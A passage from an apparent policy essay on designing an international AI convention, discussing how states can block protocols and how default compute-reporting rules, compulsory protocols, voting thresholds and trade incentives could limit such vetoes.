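Each protocol also gives reluctant governments another chance to refuse. Any one of them can block the text if adoption requires consensus, and if a majority is enough, it can still decline to ratify, as the United States did with Kyoto. Meanwhile, it can cite its membership of the convention as proof that it takes the problem seriously. Villalobos and Maas add that some governments treat minimum duties as all they have to do. They also cite Matz-Lück's argument that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, which suggests that the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

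Waiting can also change what governments want, as it did with American missile defences. A government whose companies pull ahead during the talks has less reason to accept a limit than it had when it signed.

### Choices to make at signature

Villalobos and Maas would have the convention list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. The Vienna conference's 1987 target is a good precedent, and drafters could also copy its decision to continue work before the convention entered into force. But states could negotiate as required and still fail to agree, so the parties also need a rule for what happens if they miss the deadline.

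Negotiators could write a temporary rule into the convention that applies until a protocol replaces it. For example, an annex might require reports of planned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and lower the threshold to 10²⁴ if the parties had not adopted a safety protocol within two years. A government that blocked the protocol would face a stricter reporting rule instead of none. Some governments might refuse to sign on those terms, but the others would learn this at the start rather than after several years of talks.

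The convention could also make some protocols compulsory. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols, so no state can join only the framework. An AI convention could require every party to accept a protocol on reporting and basic verification, and leave only limits on training for later. Villalobos and Maas suggest that if governments can't agree on full verification, they should include a basic system that the conference of the parties can develop without a new protocol.

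A rule allowing two-thirds or three-quarters of the parties to adopt a protocol would stop one government from blocking its text. But the conditions for entry into force can bring the veto back. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI protocol required ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States could probably prevent it from taking effect. Negotiators could avoid this by setting a lower share, but then the protocol might take effect in other countries without binding American developers.

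Incentives can discourage refusal. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and Villalobos and Maas propose making access to markets and to some benefits of AI depend on compliance. Access to advanced chips or models could attract countries that must import them. It would influence the United States much less, because it has both, and its influence on China would shrink as Chinese companies made better chips. The convention would therefore need both governments to accept the temporary rule, and the conditions for replacing it, when they signed.
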